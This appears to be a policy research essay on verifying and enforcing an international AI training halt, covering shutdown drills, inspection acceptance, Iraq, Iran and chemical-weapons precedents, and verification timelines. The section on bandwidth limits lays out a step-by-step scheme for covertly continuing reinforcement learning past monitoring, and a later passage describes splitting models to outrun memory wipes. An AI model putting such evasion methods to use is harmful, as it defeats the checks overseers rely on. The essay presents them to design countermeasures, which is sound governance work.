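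The freeze was worth having, but it left North Korea able to resume. An AI violator that stopped training but kept a saved copy of the model could also resume. If it stopped a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s on day 20, it could later finish the run on the same chips in nine days. To prevent this, the other parties would have to take custody of the chips as well as stop the run.

Roberts also notes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, because its weapons did not threaten them. A government might likewise stay out of a dispute over a secret AI project if it thought the project was aimed only at others.

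### When one of the strongest parties cheats

In 2001 Roberts could take some comfort that the worst violators were weak states, which the major powers could confront together. But the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity, so the violator best able to train a dangerous model would be one of the two countries expected to enforce the rules.

American skeptics usually worry about China. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026) argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing them. The United States has also obstructed enforcement by blocking the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

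If the United States broke the cap, it could veto any finding against itself, and China's sanctions would take months to hurt. China could resume training, but with perhaps a fifth of the American computing capacity, it would probably fall further behind rather than restore the earlier balance. If China broke the cap, the United States could win the resumed race more easily, but it would still have no quick and safe way to stop a training run on Chinese territory.

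The weaker side therefore needs a way to stop the run, and it needs to have it before the cheating starts. Mutual killswitches and jointly renewed licenses would provide this for declared chips. Scher and colleagues also suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. The stronger side gives up more under all of these arrangements, and none would cover a hidden cluster of older chips.

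### What the parties could rehearse

Shutdown drills at declared sites would be the easiest to arrange. Inspectors would pick a data center at random, order it shut down, and time how long its chips took to lose power. Some drills should include an operator who refuses or claims the order is fake. The United States and China could also each place one cluster under a joint license, let the license lapse without warning, and invite engineers to try to keep the chips running.

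Officials need practice too. An organizer could give them ambiguous evidence from a blind monitoring trial and measure how long they take to decide. The participants should be the people who would make the real decision. The accused should be innocent in some exercises, and in others the evidence should point to the United States or China, because the veto would matter most in those cases.

The parties could agree on penalties in advance and have each penalty take effect unless every party voted to cancel it. The World Trade Organization adopts its trade rulings this way. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept automatic sanctions against itself, but both might accept an automatic one-week suspension of a suspected site, since an innocent operator could soon switch its chips back on.

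Preparing to resume training quickly is harder to do safely than preparing shutdown controls, because the trained staff, finished code and large clusters it requires are also what a country needs to cheat. But a slow restart weakens deterrence. Gan illustrates this with an example in which computing power keeps growing during the halt, so a secret project that starts later needs less time to catch up. A country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake the halted leader if it started when the halt began, but less than six months if it started two years later. Both countries would voluntarily keep the agreement until about month 19 if the leader could restart immediately, but only until about month 11 if restarting took two months. These dates depend on invented payoffs.

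One test of readiness is whether the parties can show repeatedly that, once a violation is confirmed, they can cut power to the chips within a set fraction of the violator's training time, such as a third. They could probably show this at declared sites, but they could not show it for a hidden data center protected by the American or Chinese government, where the remaining options would be sabotage or force.

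No drill can show that a government would accept the burdens that Iklé thought deterrence required, so real cases would be better evidence. If inspectors suspended a large company's data center over a minor violation during the halt, and its government upheld the order despite the company's protests, other governments would have some reason to expect similar enforcement after a serious violation.

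## Whether states would accept intrusive data center inspections

Most ways of finding, checking and stopping a forbidden training run require a government to let a rival's inspectors, or devices the rival trusts, into its data centers. Governments have often refused such access to military sites, sometimes even when they had nothing to hide.

### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states avoid arms control mainly because inspections could reveal more than whether they are complying. Inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. The paper considers the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. An agreement needs enough access to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting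 state gains a military advantage, and for some weapons no level of access meets both requirements.

Coe and Vaynman express this in a bargaining model. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, a state keeps its promise not to arm when

(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects a program that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, *G* is what the violator gains from success compared with getting caught, and *k* is the cost of the program. The left side is the reward the violator expects to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

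This example uses invented values of 10% for λ, 5 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*. If spies alone would detect the program 20% of the time, the left side is 1.4 and the right side is 2.5, so the state cheats. Inspections that raise detection to 60% lift the left side to 3.2, and the state complies. But the other side may also learn from the inspections how to win a war or an arms race more cheaply. It would then have less to gain from the agreement and could offer a smaller reward. If *S* falls to 2, the left side drops to about 1.3 and the agreement fails, even though inspectors would catch most cheating.

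The historical evidence fits this account fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships worked better because spies could count the ships. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They compared 24 of them, asking how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology:

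| | Narrow range of uses | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone", and AI data centers seem to belong in or near it. The same chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, and banks, hospitals and armies all use them. This weakens the common comparison with nuclear inspections, which states could tolerate partly because inspectors in enrichment plants learned little about the rest of the economy.

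Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate, and some features of AI make inspections easier to accept. War on the Rocks places training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are large physical installations with a concentrated supply chain but may combine permitted research with military work. Inference-only chips, if they worked as intended, would make inspections less intrusive.

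### What an inspector could learn

| Information | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without training it; a model with 70 billion parameters fits on a portable drive |
| Training code and methods | Build similar models with fewer chips |
| Customer data | Spy on companies, officials and private citizens |
| Military and intelligence work | Learn which sites to watch or attack |
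| Spare capacity and bottlenecks | Estimate how fast the state could expand training, and where sabotage would do the most damage |

Even summary data can reveal secrets if a rival collects it for long enough. War on the Rocks suggests that a series of reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, so the host cannot know how much it is disclosing.

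Plans for enforcement make the disclosure more dangerous. MIRI's draft would permit sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware in some circumstances, so its register of data centers could also serve as a list of targets. Governments do worry that inspections could expose them to attack. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine attack them.

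### Limiting what inspectors learn

The Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access rules allow a host to cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. But the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is lawful.

Chemical plants may log off their computers during an inspection. Similar rules would suit a visit to count AI chips or to confirm that a suspicious warehouse contains none. They are less useful for checking what chips are doing, because the inspector would need to examine the computers.

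The parties could instead install devices that examine sensitive data on site and report only a narrow answer, such as whether the chips ran approved models that day. Nuclear experts have worked on this idea for decades. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists developed instruments that would measure a weapon component behind an "information barrier" and show only whether it passed, but the governments never used the system.

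The host fears that a verification device will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show a pass. If both sides build several identical copies, they can take apart a random selection and install the rest. This protects against a tampered copy but not against a design flaw that only one side has noticed.

War on the Rocks proposes a further requirement, "filterability", meaning that the host must be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A host could, for example, hold each day's report until it had read it. But a site with 100,000 H100s passes 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so this delay could make detection too late. War on the Rocks considers it conjecture that filterable monitoring of AI would work against a hostile state.

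Narrow answers also become less useful after an alarm. If a device reports a failure, inspectors need the details it was designed to hide so they can find out whether the device has broken or the operator has cheated. The parties would have to agree in advance how much more the host must reveal after each kind of alarm.

### Inspection as the price of resuming

If training can resume only under inspection, each government will compare what it gains from training with what it loses by letting inspectors in:

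| State | What it gains from resuming | What inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | A chance to use its lead, which a halt erodes | The most advanced models and training methods |
| Close rival | New models, but also a return to a race it was losing | Its shortage of chips and its progress in making them |
| State without frontier developers | Better AI services, along with a share of the danger | Little, unless it hosts foreign data centers |

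The leader has the strongest reason to accept inspections in order to resume training, unless it expects to win a lasting monopoly and would rather resume without inspectors. A close rival might prefer a longer halt while it builds chip factories. But it would also value access to the leader's sites, where it could learn more than the leader would learn from inspecting its sites. Better protection of secrets would therefore make inspections easier for the leader to accept but less attractive to the rival.

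Suppose resuming training is worth 10 to the leading state and 4 to its rival, and each would lose 6 by accepting inspections. The leader would still gain 4, but the rival would lose 2 overall and so would refuse. The leader could offer the rival something worth between 2 and 4, such as access to better chips. If better inspection devices instead reduced each state's loss to 3, both would accept without such an offer.

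Access to chips may be a weaker incentive to accept inspections than it once was. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under license, while it builds its own. Bessent has an interest in presenting American export policy as harmless, but falling Chinese demand would weaken Washington's bargaining position.

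States without frontier developers would probably find inspection easiest to accept, though their consent matters least for ending a halt. Malaysia is an exception because it hosts many foreign chips, and intrusive inspections could drive its customers elsewhere. The others might want a say in the decision to resume training, since a dangerous model would threaten them too.

### Relief for inspection in Iraq and Iran

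Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers, under international inspection. Iraq could sell oil freely again once the Council agreed that it had complied, a decision any permanent member could veto.

Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present, and concealed its biological weapons program until 1995. Inspectors therefore had good reason to doubt its later denials. The promise of sanctions relief also lost credibility. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In 1998 Congress made removing Saddam Hussein's government official US policy. Early the next year, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection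 commission's equipment to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them to overthrow Saddam, not because it was hiding weapons. This explanation fits the later 1990s, since investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, but it fits the years before 1995 less well. In either period, Iraq's leaders had little reason to accept more inspection for a reward they did not expect to receive.

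The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set out a clearer exchange. Iran had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, ship most of its enriched uranium abroad and fill the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. On January 16, 2016, six months after negotiators concluded the agreement, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken these steps. The United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

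An AI moratorium could end in a similar way, with training permitted on the day an independent judge confirms that a fixed list of tasks is complete. Iran's case suggests that this arrangement can persuade a suspicious government to admit inspectors. But some of the access Iran gave would be too slow for AI. Disputes over undeclared sites could take 24 days, long enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s to complete more than four-fifths of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

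### Whether acceptance would last

The Iranian exchange lasted less than two and a half years. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and stopped the agreement's additional inspections in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and Iranian officials said the agency's critical reporting had given the attackers a pretext.

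A government that admitted data center inspectors to end an AI training moratorium would have less reason to let them stay once its companies were training again. Threatening another moratorium might not persuade it to let them stay, because by then investors would have put money into new data centers and each side would fear falling behind.

The parties could make permission to train temporary. If each large run needed a new license, and no site that had refused inspectors could get one, a government would have to keep accepting inspections to continue large runs. The Iran agreement had a similar provision for UN sanctions, which would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025, but at the end of that year inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites.

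States have accepted inspections for longer when the inspections were mutual. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept resident inspectors beside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections continued after the Soviet Union collapsed and ended on schedule in 2001, after 13 years. But they covered a narrow class of missiles that both sides were giving up, whereas AI inspectors would examine technology that both sides were competing to improve.

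Changes of government can also affect whether states accept inspections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If she is right, a halt might end during an unusual period of openness between Washington and Beijing, and the inspections would have to continue after that period ended.

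### Challenge inspections of chemical sites

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. On paper, this rule is much stronger than MIRI's draft, which gives the United States and China vetoes.

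No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years. The United States has accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention but has not requested an inspection of either. A request might expose an intelligence source or provoke a counter-request, and inspectors who found nothing would appear to clear the suspect. The host can also keep inspectors off the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which gives it time to remove evidence. In 108 hours, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP.

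The United States has been ambivalent about intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1984 it proposed inspections that states could not refuse. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials worried more about secrets at their own sites, and by 1991 they wanted weaker rules. The law Congress passed to carry out the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

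Routine inspections have a much better record. Inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial chemical plants, whose owners, like those of data centers, have trade secrets to protect. This gives some reason to expect states to accept regular monitoring of declared data centers, but little reason to expect them to accept surprise visits to suspected secret ones.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted so far

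China's clearest reaction to chip monitoring came in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had earlier proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches. Because the regulator was objecting to a one-sided system under American control, its reaction suggests that China would reject devices it could not examine, but not necessarily jointly built ones that also monitored American chips.

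On September 24, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. The next day the White House announced the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". China confirmed the dialogue in nearly the same words but kept the term "AI". In both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments also promised a channel for reporting incidents. China later described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

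Even the incident channel raises disclosure concerns, though an accident report reveals far less than a permanent device in a data center would. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

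The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI provides almost no evidence about whether either government would admit inspectors. The two met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made by AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

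Trump's "joint guardrails" also came without a timetable or a way to apply them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". It also quotes Bessent as saying the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. These statements leave room for safety rules but sound hostile to a halt.

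Little had changed by early December. On December 3 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, praised the separate meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen as a new model of coordination, but did not mention AI (TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model*). British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate common AI standards before a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The enikos.gr article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarizes Politico's reporting, says that he would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form his "pact" would take.

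### What would count as real acceptance

Reciprocal trial visits would be better evidence of whether states would accept inspections than further summit statements. The United States and China could each list ten large data centers and let the other choose one to visit at 24 hours' notice. The visitors would count the chips and install a jointly vetted device for a month. Afterwards both sides would examine everything the device had recorded.

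The trial should measure how much sensitive information the device reveals, as well as how well it detects violations. Each host could give the recordings to its own analysts and ask them to work out the host's experiment schedule, spare capacity and customers. If they succeeded, a rival probably could too, and the engineers would have to make the device report less. Each government would then have evidence of how much an inspection would reveal about its data centers.

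Even a willing host might offer only harmless sites, so later visits should include sites the inspectors choose. Both countries would need laws that let inspectors into privately owned data centers, without a broad exemption like the one in the US chemical weapons law. The strongest evidence of willingness would be if a government accepted an unfavorable finding about one of its own sites, or kept admitting inspectors during a serious dispute over something else, such as Taiwan or trade.

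## How long readiness would take and whether a halt would speed it up

Published estimates of how long the parts of a verification system would take range from under a year to eight years, with shorter times for measures involving people, records and cables and longer ones for new chips. Most come from Scher and Thiergart, who estimated in November 2024 how long each of several dozen mechanisms would take to design and put in place. They assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the September 11 attacks. They called their assumptions "very optimistic" and had low confidence in most of the figures.

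| Component | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspectors who count chips | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Short notice, no figure | Baker and colleagues |
| Removing fast cables and limiting bandwidth | Within 1 year | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | Probably within 1 year, with some leakage | *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* |
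| Recognizing approved work by its power use and similar signs | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| A secure processor sealed in beside each existing chip | 1–2 years to develop, 1 year to make and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2–5 years, including replacing old chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| Chips that count their own operations | 1.5–4 years to develop, 4 years to spread | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

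The last two rows describe similar work, but their estimates differ by several years, largely because they assume chips are replaced at different speeds. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled every year and every new chip had the security feature, about 96% of the stock would have it after three years. If a halt weakened demand and factories replaced only a tenth of the stock each year, 30% would have it after the same period. A halt could therefore slow the longest step, replacing chips, unless owners switched off their old ones.

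### What could start at once

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the most readily available layers of verification. Inspectors could also start quickly. In an appendix to MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues propose monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take up to two years. But this timetable starts when the agreement takes effect and assumes governments have already located the larger clusters, trained staff and prepared buildings for chips that have to move.

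Limiting the data that cables carry into server racks is another early option. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack answering users in text needs to receive about 20 kilobytes per second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes per second would still allow ordinary service. Its author thinks that governments could securely impose such a limit with a year's notice.

The difficulty is reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than older kinds of training. The author describes how a developer might continue it under a bandwidth limit, even if inspectors also recomputed some outputs:

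1. The developer hides 5% of its chips and declares that the other 95% are running an approved model.
2. The declared chips secretly generate attempts at tasks, using the model in training.
3. The best 1% of those attempts leave the site disguised as the small errors that inspectors tolerate when they recompute outputs.
4. The hidden chips train on these attempts and send back an updated part of the model. Three gigabytes would take about eight hours to arrive.

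The author thinks training might continue at close to its normal efficiency, because most attempts teach a model little and developers can discard them. The author asks for three stricter checks, each of which blocks one step of the secret training. Fuller accounting for the declared chips' work would prevent most of the generation of attempts, more exact recomputation would keep the attempts from getting out, and frequent memory wipes would erase an update before it fully arrived.

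The author expects any one of these checks to hold for at least a year, unless AI greatly speeds up the search for ways around it. Governments could use that year to build stronger checks. The plan is useful for a short halt, but it is based on about a week of research by one person, who doubted that memory wipes were practical.

### What still needs research

Baker and colleagues list the main unsolved problems in verifying large-scale computing. They include:

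- building network taps, and proving from the traffic they copy that a cluster ran only its declared work
- detecting code or data that an operator has designed to fool a rerun
- predicting how much computing and power a declared job should need
- making server enclosures that nobody can open unnoticed
- checking that a finished chip matches its published design
- building small computing clusters that rival states both trust

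The list has no dates, but the trusted clusters, where inspectors would rerun declared work, could delay several other methods. Scher and Thiergart warn that both sides would need confidence that no supplier, from the chip designer to the memory maker, had planted a weakness in the hardware. They think building that confidence could take years of collaboration, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough. The one-year estimate for recomputation therefore looks too short for rivals, even if the technique is ready by then.

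Slow progress so far is weak evidence of how hard these problems are, because few people have worked on them. Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems had received little or no research by early 2025. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* dates the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3, and in 2026 Amodo was building its pilot on a single rack.

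The parties could save time by accepting a lower standard for governance hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this hardware should reliably show signs of tampering, as nuclear seals do, but need not make tampering impossible. It also points out that the H100 chip already counts its own operations. Cooperative operators could report those counts soon, but a hostile operator could alter them through the chip's firmware.

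### A building program for a halt

The gradual route in MIRI's draft has six stages. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would start with declarations and joint research, test ways of checking chip use in the third stage, and halt training only in the fourth.

If governments halted first, they could do the same work in a different order. The program below combines MIRI's chip timetable and power-off rule with the tests from earlier sections. Its figures are examples, based on ruling out a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

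| Stage | Work | Evidence that closes the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Owners declare their chips, and inspectors compare their counts with sales and factory records | Each country's unexplained gap is below 8,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors have found chips that an organizer hid as a test |
| Shutdown or sealing | Operators switch off chips that inspectors cannot check, and remove fast cables from the rest | Surprise visits to randomly chosen sites find the seals, cables and power readings as declared |
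| Trial monitoring | Both countries install taps, sensors and recomputation equipment at a few sites | For six months, inspectors account for the agreed share of computing with few false alarms, and the host's analysts cannot extract secrets from the recordings |
| Adversarial tests | Red teams that know the whole design attempt hidden training | Inspectors catch 29 runs in a row for each known method of cheating, early enough to stop them |
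| Limited reopening | A few sites train up to a low cap under licenses that expire | For a year, inspectors reproduce samples of every run and resolve every alarm on time, and operators obey surprise shutdown orders |

Some stages could overlap. Engineers could start trial monitoring at large sites while inspectors were still looking for small clusters. But mass production of devices should wait for the adversarial tests, as Baker and colleagues recommend, because otherwise factories might make a million with the same flaw.

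According to published figures, developing, making and fitting secure processors for existing chips would take two to three years. If adversarial testing added six to twelve months and the limited reopening lasted a year, wider training could resume after roughly three and a half to five years. The upper figure matches the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for verifying rules on data centers, but the two estimates are not independent, because Scher worked on both.

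Failed tests would add to this time. If each redesign took six months and had an even chance of passing, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three in a row would fail, adding a year and a half. The parties should expect some failures, because a red team that never defeats the verification system has probably not tried hard enough.

The parties would also need a date for deciding what to do if a stage remained unfinished. MIRI's draft already requires a review conference after three years. By then the parties should know whether the secure processors work, and they could use the conference to choose among another round of tests, a different method, and a different condition for ending the halt.

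### What Project Vela delivered

Project Vela is the closest historical test of whether a halt speeds up verification. The Pentagon's research agency started it in September 1959, ten months into the nuclear testing moratorium. One branch studied underground explosions, and the others developed ground instruments and satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

| Date | Result | Later use |
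|---|---|---|
| 1961–67 | About 120 standardized seismic stations in some 60 countries | Better separation of explosions from earthquakes, which helped in monitoring the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 |
| October 1963 | The first pair of Vela satellites | Monitoring the ban on tests in the atmosphere and in space, which had taken effect a week earlier |
| 1964 and 1966 | Two explosions at the same site in a Mississippi salt dome, the second in the cavity left by the first | A measurement of how well a cavity muffles an explosion |
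| 1965 onward | Large groups of linked seismometers, first in Montana and later in Norway | A design that the monitoring network of the 1996 test ban also uses |

The moratorium gave the United States a reason to start the research but collapsed before most of these results came. The research continued because the government still wanted to monitor Soviet tests and negotiate a treaty. An AI verification program would need a similar reason to continue if an AI moratorium collapsed, such as enforcing export controls.

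Some of Vela's most useful experiments also required nuclear explosions, so nobody could run them while all such explosions were forbidden. During the moratorium, American and Soviet negotiators discussed allowing explosions for seismic research but could not agree on safeguards against using them to develop weapons. Vela's first nuclear explosion was in October 1963. The Mississippi tests, for example, later showed that a cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, not the 300 that Latter had calculated.

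### What a halt would add and take away

A halt would free up people with relevant skills. Scher and Thiergart gave a medium feasibility rating to mechanisms that fewer than 200 experts could probably work out in a year. Two hundred people is about 4% of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. But Baker and colleagues think experience in computer security would be especially useful, and many of the researchers freed by a halt would lack it.

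Owners of idle chips would also have a strong reason to fund verification. If a $3 billion cluster of 100,000 H100s lasts five years, a shutdown wastes about $1.6 million a day, so the $4.1 million in grants from 2024 equals the loss from two and a half idle days. The incentive is weaker for companies that can keep selling access to existing models. Governments could spend far more on verification today without halting training.

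The strongest argument for halting first is that a halt would slow the rate at which verification gets harder. Suppose inspectors need to find hidden clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents today, and their tools take four years to build. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same training will then need only about 120 H100-equivalents, so inspectors will have to find clusters that small. If a halt cut the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the figure would be about 2,000. Nobody knows whether a halt would slow progress that much, because no government has tried to restrict research on algorithms.

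A halt could also slow readiness, because engineers can't test equipment for monitoring large training runs if there are none. MIRI's draft would allow runs up to 10^24 FLOP, which would help, but a monitor that works on 1,000 chips may fail on 100,000. The parties could solve this by retraining an old model whose weights are already public, using the original code and data, and then erasing the result. Inspectors would see a realistic large run, and nobody would gain a new model. The draft would need an exemption for such runs.

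Red teams would need an exemption too. The draft restricts research on training outside monitored facilities and on methods designed to evade its limits, and a good red team has to study both. Officials could classify such work as controlled and let it continue under supervision, but its results would also help a violator.

A halt could also prompt governments to hide chips, although announcing a serious verification program without a halt would give them much the same warning. A state that preferred that training not resume could also withhold its help with verification research. The draft leaves the details of each state's support for this research to a future annex, so a state could contribute very little without clearly breaking the agreement.

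### If AI speeds up research faster than verification

All these timetables could fail if AI systems took over much of the research on AI. A developer can copy an improved training method to every data center in a day because it is software. AI could help design and attack verification tools, but it would do less to speed up the manufacture and installation of a million devices, such as better network taps.

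*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that "all bets are off" in this case. Researchers might find a way to divide a model into thousands of parts of about 10 megabytes each. At 100 kilobytes per second, one part would arrive in under two minutes, before the next memory wipe. Or developers might train a small model on every rack instead of one large model, and send out only the results of each experiment. They could discover better algorithms this way without exceeding the bandwidth limit.

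Automation would also weaken the layers of verification that rely on people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. If AI systems did most of the engineering, a secret project would need far fewer people, though some would still have to build and maintain the data center.

A ban on training would not prevent this, because existing models could do the research through inference. If algorithms then improved tenfold a year, the hidden cluster that inspectors had to find would shrink from 10,000 chips to 10 within three years, and no building program would catch up. The remaining options would be to stop using AI for AI research, which is hard to verify, or to switch off most of the chips. Scher and colleagues accept that chips might have to stay off until monitoring technology matures. If AI research were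 automated quickly, they could have to stay off indefinitely.

### Findings that would favor one order over the other

The choice between halting first and building the tools first depends most on how soon a dangerous model could arrive. If it is less than about three and a half years away, the tools would probably be finished too late even on an optimistic schedule, which favors halting first. If it is ten years away, governments have time to build and test the tools before asking anyone to stop. Building first also depends on having some warning. Fist and colleagues point out that automated research could speed up progress with little notice, and that much of the best evidence about it stays inside companies. Waiting would be less risky if companies disclosed how much of their research AI was doing.

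If measurements showed algorithmic progress slowing among researchers with little computing power, that would favor halting first, because it would suggest that a halt makes the inspectors' task easier. Continued fast progress would remove much of that advantage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip manufacturing may stop being concentrated in a few companies at about the time the most important devices are ready. If new manufacturers appeared sooner than expected, governments would have to register chips and start developing the devices early under either plan.

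Governments could run one informative experiment now, without a treaty. They would give a red team a cluster with its fast cables removed and each rack limited to 100 kilobytes per second, plus a separate site with 5% as many chips to represent a hidden data center. The team would try to continue reinforcement learning. If training slowed tenfold, the case for stopping first would be much stronger, because crude controls could protect a halt while engineers built better ones. If training barely slowed, a halt that left inference running would mainly restrain honest developers, and governments would have to build better tools first or be willing to switch the chips off.
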